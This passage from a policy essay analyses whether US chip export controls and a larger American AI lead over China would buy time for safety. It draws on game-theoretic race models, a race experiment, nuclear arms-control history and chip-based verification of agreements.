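The calculation also assumes that the American lab slows down. If it continues at full speed while controls hold the Chinese lab to 0.75 of that speed, the lead grows by about a week every month and after two years reaches 12 months, but nobody has gained any time for safety. Anthropic's favourable scenario from May is similar, with a lead that is still growing in 2028.

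### The labs in front also race each other

Holding China back removes one of the American labs' reasons to hurry, but the several labs that share the lead over China still compete with one another.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimated how strong the remaining reasons could be. Gan modelled three labs during a "takeoff" that starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains by arriving early but bears only part of the risk it adds. In the model, racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much compute goes into research would stretch it to 69 months. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals slow down only partially.

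Gan's assumptions of 18 months and a corresponding 75% chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The precise results therefore don't mean much, but the incentive behind them doesn't depend on China, because Gan's model includes no foreign rival.

On September 29, 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and Gan expects that it won't slow the race. Amodei once said that without chip sales to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work it out. Until they reach an agreement, a longer lead over China won't by itself give anyone more time for safety.

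### The race model

The best-known mathematical treatment of close races comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*.
- It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
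- Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. The answer depends on whether the teams know their own capabilities and each other's. Putting *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

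| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk of disaster in all three rows. More information also raises it, at least with two teams, because a team that knows it has a close rival will take risks to beat it. A larger *μ* lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than risk-taking and teams gain less by neglecting safety. If *μ* were 1, two teams that knew neither their own capability nor each other's would face a 50% chance of disaster.

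The result that matters most for Anthropic is for the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability. If the best team is ahead of the second by Δ, it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. It can afford that much safety because the second team would have to take too large a risk to overtake it. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.25 gives a 75% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.5 gives 50%. This supports the claim that close races are dangerous, and that a leader with more room will use some of it for safety.

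But the same formula includes enmity (*e*), and halving it has the same benefit as doubling the lead. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology or merging projects.

Jeffrey Ding also used this model, against Anthropic. In a footnote to ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he doubted that a large American lead is necessarily safer and quoted the model's finding that adding teams can reduce the danger. His doubt is reasonable, but this finding is weak support for it. The finding is about the number of teams, in the case where each knows only its own capability, not the size of a lead. It also applies mainly where the danger is already small. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

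The model leaves out much of what Anthropic and its critics disagree about. The teams choose once and can't negotiate, so it gives no evidence about bargaining power. The lead comes from luck, not from one team cutting off another's chips. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so a reckless team in second place is harmless. But Amodei fears that Chinese projects will run the risks American companies avoid, and a Chinese lab could presumably lose control of a dangerous system whether or not it built one first.

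*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes two of these assumptions. In its model, the losing state can also cause a disaster, so the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness matters. Luck also affects who wins, which makes public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge unless even a small lead nearly guarantees victory. The case for proposals such as embedded evaluators, which would tell labs and governments more about one another, therefore depends partly on whether recursive self-improvement makes small leads decisive.

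### A rival that is behind may take more risks

Slowing China also affects how Chinese labs behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the second-place state is far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, a wide gap is safer than a close race. If it is hostile and nearly as capable as the leader, it gambles by deploying early, and the risk to both states falls when it catches up. The paper compares such a state to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner, whereas a runner who is level has less reason to cheat and one who is hopelessly behind gives up.

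On this account, the worst situation for safety is one where China is behind but still in contention, which is roughly where most estimates put it in 2026. Controls that added a few months to the American lead could make Chinese labs more reckless, while adding years might discourage them from racing. The model doesn't measure the lead in months or years, so it can't be used to judge whether Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be enough.

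*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence that being ahead encourages safe development and being behind discourages it. In the experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players who were ahead tended to choose it less. The most reliable predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice, and players copied unsafe development.

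The two researchers planned to test whether the level of risk and players' attitudes to risk affected their choices, and found no significant effect of either. They examined race position afterwards, and being ahead had a statistically significant effect in only one of their two fullest analyses. The risk in the game also fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both countries. The experiment is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that a wider gap can make the leader more careful and the follower less careful.

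### Bargaining from far ahead

The history of nuclear arms control gives mixed support to Anthropic's claim that engagement goes best when the American lead is large. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected the plan. The two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests fits the claim better, since the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

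Parity calmed the nuclear missile race, but it might not calm an AI race. Stafford and Trager (2022) note in *The IAEA Solution* that once a country can destroy its enemy, being able to do it twice adds little, whereas a better AI system may keep bringing advantages.

Stafford and Trager's own model gives a different reason to doubt that a bigger lead always helps bargaining. When the prize for coming first is large, the two sides avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is far enough ahead doesn't need a deal. It may promise to pay the other side not to race, but both know it will have no reason to keep paying once the other side can no longer catch up, so the weaker side refuses at the start. Their solution is for the leader to share some of its technology, which keeps the weaker side strong enough to return to the race if the leader cheats.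 The nuclear powers made a similar offer when they promised civilian nuclear help to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

Anthropic wants almost the opposite, a growing lead and less technology going to China. That would give Beijing more reason to want a deal but would also make a deal harder for it to trust.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied pacing directly, with two companies whose capabilities can outrun a slowly rising level of safety. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Both sides race when the risk of disaster is low, but permanent racing is no longer stable when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or pace, depending on what each side expects of the other. A leader that slows down against a rival that always races gives up its lead for a short period of safety. In one example,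 this lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5% compared with racing.

The leader does better if the rival will also slow down later. In Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative outcome, the follower races until it catches up, the leader waits for it, and the two then pace themselves together. Amodei wants a global slowdown that preserves the American lead, at least in the near term, but this kind of cooperation would use up that lead. Companies in the model care only about profit, though, whereas a government that fears military domination would be more reluctant to let its rival catch up.

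A simple joint slowdown would also face an objection that Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein expect from Beijing, that China would stay in second place permanently. If both countries work at half speed, *f* equals *g* and a six-month lead lasts forever. A deal could instead let China go slightly faster. If the US works at *f* = 0.5 and China at *g* = 0.6, China would catch up in 60 months, and American labs would gain 30 months for safety. Washington might well reject those terms, but they would address Beijing's expected objection.

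The obvious way to carry out the threat of throttling that Goldstein and Salib recommend would be to limit China's access to chips and other technology. They had taken a gentler position in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), arguing that China's progress called for collaboration. The threat is compatible with that position because it only works if the United States will refrain from throttling when China agrees. Amodei's terms for his coalition don't promise this.

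China can make threats too. It has reduced its dependence on the American market and has already held back shipments of critical minerals and magnets, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Rhodium Group expects that Washington won't fully commit to strict controls, partly because it fears retaliation. A trade dispute could therefore cancel out some of the bargaining power that the United States gains from a lead in AI.

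Fear of AI might persuade Beijing more effectively than American pressure. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that China has to become properly scared. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), Scott Singer thought Beijing's rejection of pacing probably reflected geopolitics and might change as Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, controls have a hidden drawback for safety, because they delay the point at which Chinese labs have models that frighten them. Chinese experts can learn from American accidents in the meantime, but those are easier to treat as an American problem, as Hu Xijin did.

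### The security dilemma

The most common objection to seeking a lead is that it provokes the other side and creates the security dilemma behind Suleyman's warning about a new Cold War. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The two are hard to tell apart in AI, as the Chinese request for Anthropic's Mythos model showed, and the chips used to train such models have even more uses.

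Beijing can also read about American motives in public statements. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority, and he called the best outcome an "eternal 1991". Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes how this can sound in China. Its American columnist told a meeting in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. A Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

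The race model can express the objection in numbers. Suppose the lead Δ is 0.25 and enmity *e* is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. Export controls then raise the lead to 0.4, but Beijing takes them as an attack, the hostility becomes mutual, and *e* rises to 1. Safety falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60% despite the larger lead.

Amodei could reply that the Chinese Communist Party wants to dominate, in which case American restraint wouldn't reassure it. China's chip policy can't show whether he would be right, because a government might try to build its own chips out of either fear or ambition.

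The diplomatic record offers him a better defence, because the chip controls clearly haven't prevented talks. In November 2024, two years into the controls, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls that agreement modest. The two governments set up their AI dialogue in September 2026, and Trump and Xi met again on the day the new rule on remote access took effect.

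These agreements required little of either side, however. The day before the September visit began, Campbell (2026) argued in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst dangers was possible. Beijing can promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons without losing ground in the AI race. Agreeing to a slowdown would be a major sacrifice, and there is no example yet of China making one like it while the controls are in force.

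### Controls and the means of verification

In the same footnote, Ding welcomed Anthropic's wish to engage China on safety but also objected that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if "on-chip verification" turns out to be useful. On-chip verification means building features into chips that let outsiders check where the chips are or what they are doing.

Chips are useful for verifying an agreement because a lab can hide its code much more easily than thousands of specialised processors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the computation used in a training run, which inspectors would verify by tracking AI chips and checking how labs use them. If most Chinese labs ran on Nvidia chips, the American and Chinese governments could at least negotiate about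 a single design. Export controls push those labs towards Huawei, whose chips American inspectors know less about and have no say in.

Export controls also make the technology for verifying an agreement look hostile. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* recommends compulsory location checks on advanced chips to catch smugglers, and a treaty inspector might want nearly the same feature. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking. Chinese officials who first encounter on-chip verification as a way to enforce an embargo will be harder to persuade that it can serve an agreement.

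Smuggling would also complicate an agreement that required each country to declare its chips, because a Chinese company with smuggled chips couldn't declare them without admitting how it got them. Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty.

Verification would still be possible. Inspectors could visit data centres, measure their electricity use, or check chips made in either country with equipment that both sides had examined. Strict controls might simplify the job by leaving fewer chips in China to count. Ding allowed that the controls could be justified despite this drawback, and asked mainly that their supporters acknowledge it. Singer described the science of verification as "nascent", so it is too early to know how much would depend on the chips. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the problem deserves attention, because the longer a lab can hide its best systems, the further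 it can get ahead before its rival notices, and the harder it is to keep both sides pacing.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its chips?

Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement of controls would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from six to one to twelve to one. If American compute is the same either way, Chinese firms would have half as much compute as they would otherwise. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which would put Chinese labs at √0.5 ≈ 0.71 of their normal speed, close to the 0.75 in the example above. The real slowdown could be smaller, because a lab that is short of chips can protect its research by serving fewer customers.

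Under the same assumption, an American lab would have to cut its research compute to a quarter of what it would otherwise use to work at half speed. In Gan's model, a lab that only halves the share of its compute going into research reaches the end of the takeoff in about 22 months instead of 18, partly because its total compute keeps growing.

The effect of strict controls by 2030 depends on how fast China's chip production grows and whether the controls speed it up. If the controls don't affect growth, Rhodium Group's ratios imply that they would leave Chinese firms with about 29% of the compute they would have under a looser policy with slow growth, and 60% with fast growth. Both are large reductions. But if the controls turn slow growth into fast growth, Rhodium's ratio would be five to one under either policy. The controls would then have gained nothing by 2030, though they would still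 have slowed Chinese labs in the years before.

Analysts disagree about how much the controls drive Chinese chipmaking. Rhodium Group wrote in *Back to the Future* that the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. In 2026, researchers at the American Enterprise Institute found that Chinese chipmakers were expanding much faster than American officials had expected. Both findings fit the view that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking.

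CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, argued that the idea of keeping China "hooked" on American technology contradicts everything known about Beijing's pursuit of self-reliance. That pursuit predates the export controls. China's Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, set targets for domestic chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) went further and claimed that China didn't want the chips Trump had agreed to sell.

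Export controls affect Chinese labs because the labs want the restricted chips. Chinese companies have smuggled them and rented them abroad, and their executives complain about the shortage. The Chinese government wants independence from Nvidia, but the labs want Nvidia's chips, at least until Chinese ones are as good. Selling more chips would therefore help the labs now without making the government give up China's own chip industry. This weakens both Jensen Huang's case for sales and the argument that the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance.

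The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs in the short run and given Chinese chipmakers more guaranteed customers in the long run. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concluded that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommended combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. A delay may be enough for Anthropic's argument if the dangerous period comes soon and American labs use the delay to work on safety.

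Nobody has yet measured the delay. Chinese labs were releasing models close to the American frontier in the summer of 2026, but they still had access to rented chips and distilled American models. The November rule will test the controls better. Its grace period for existing data centres ends in mid-February 2027, so if rented chips matter as much as Anthropic believes, the gaps between major Chinese releases should lengthen later that year.
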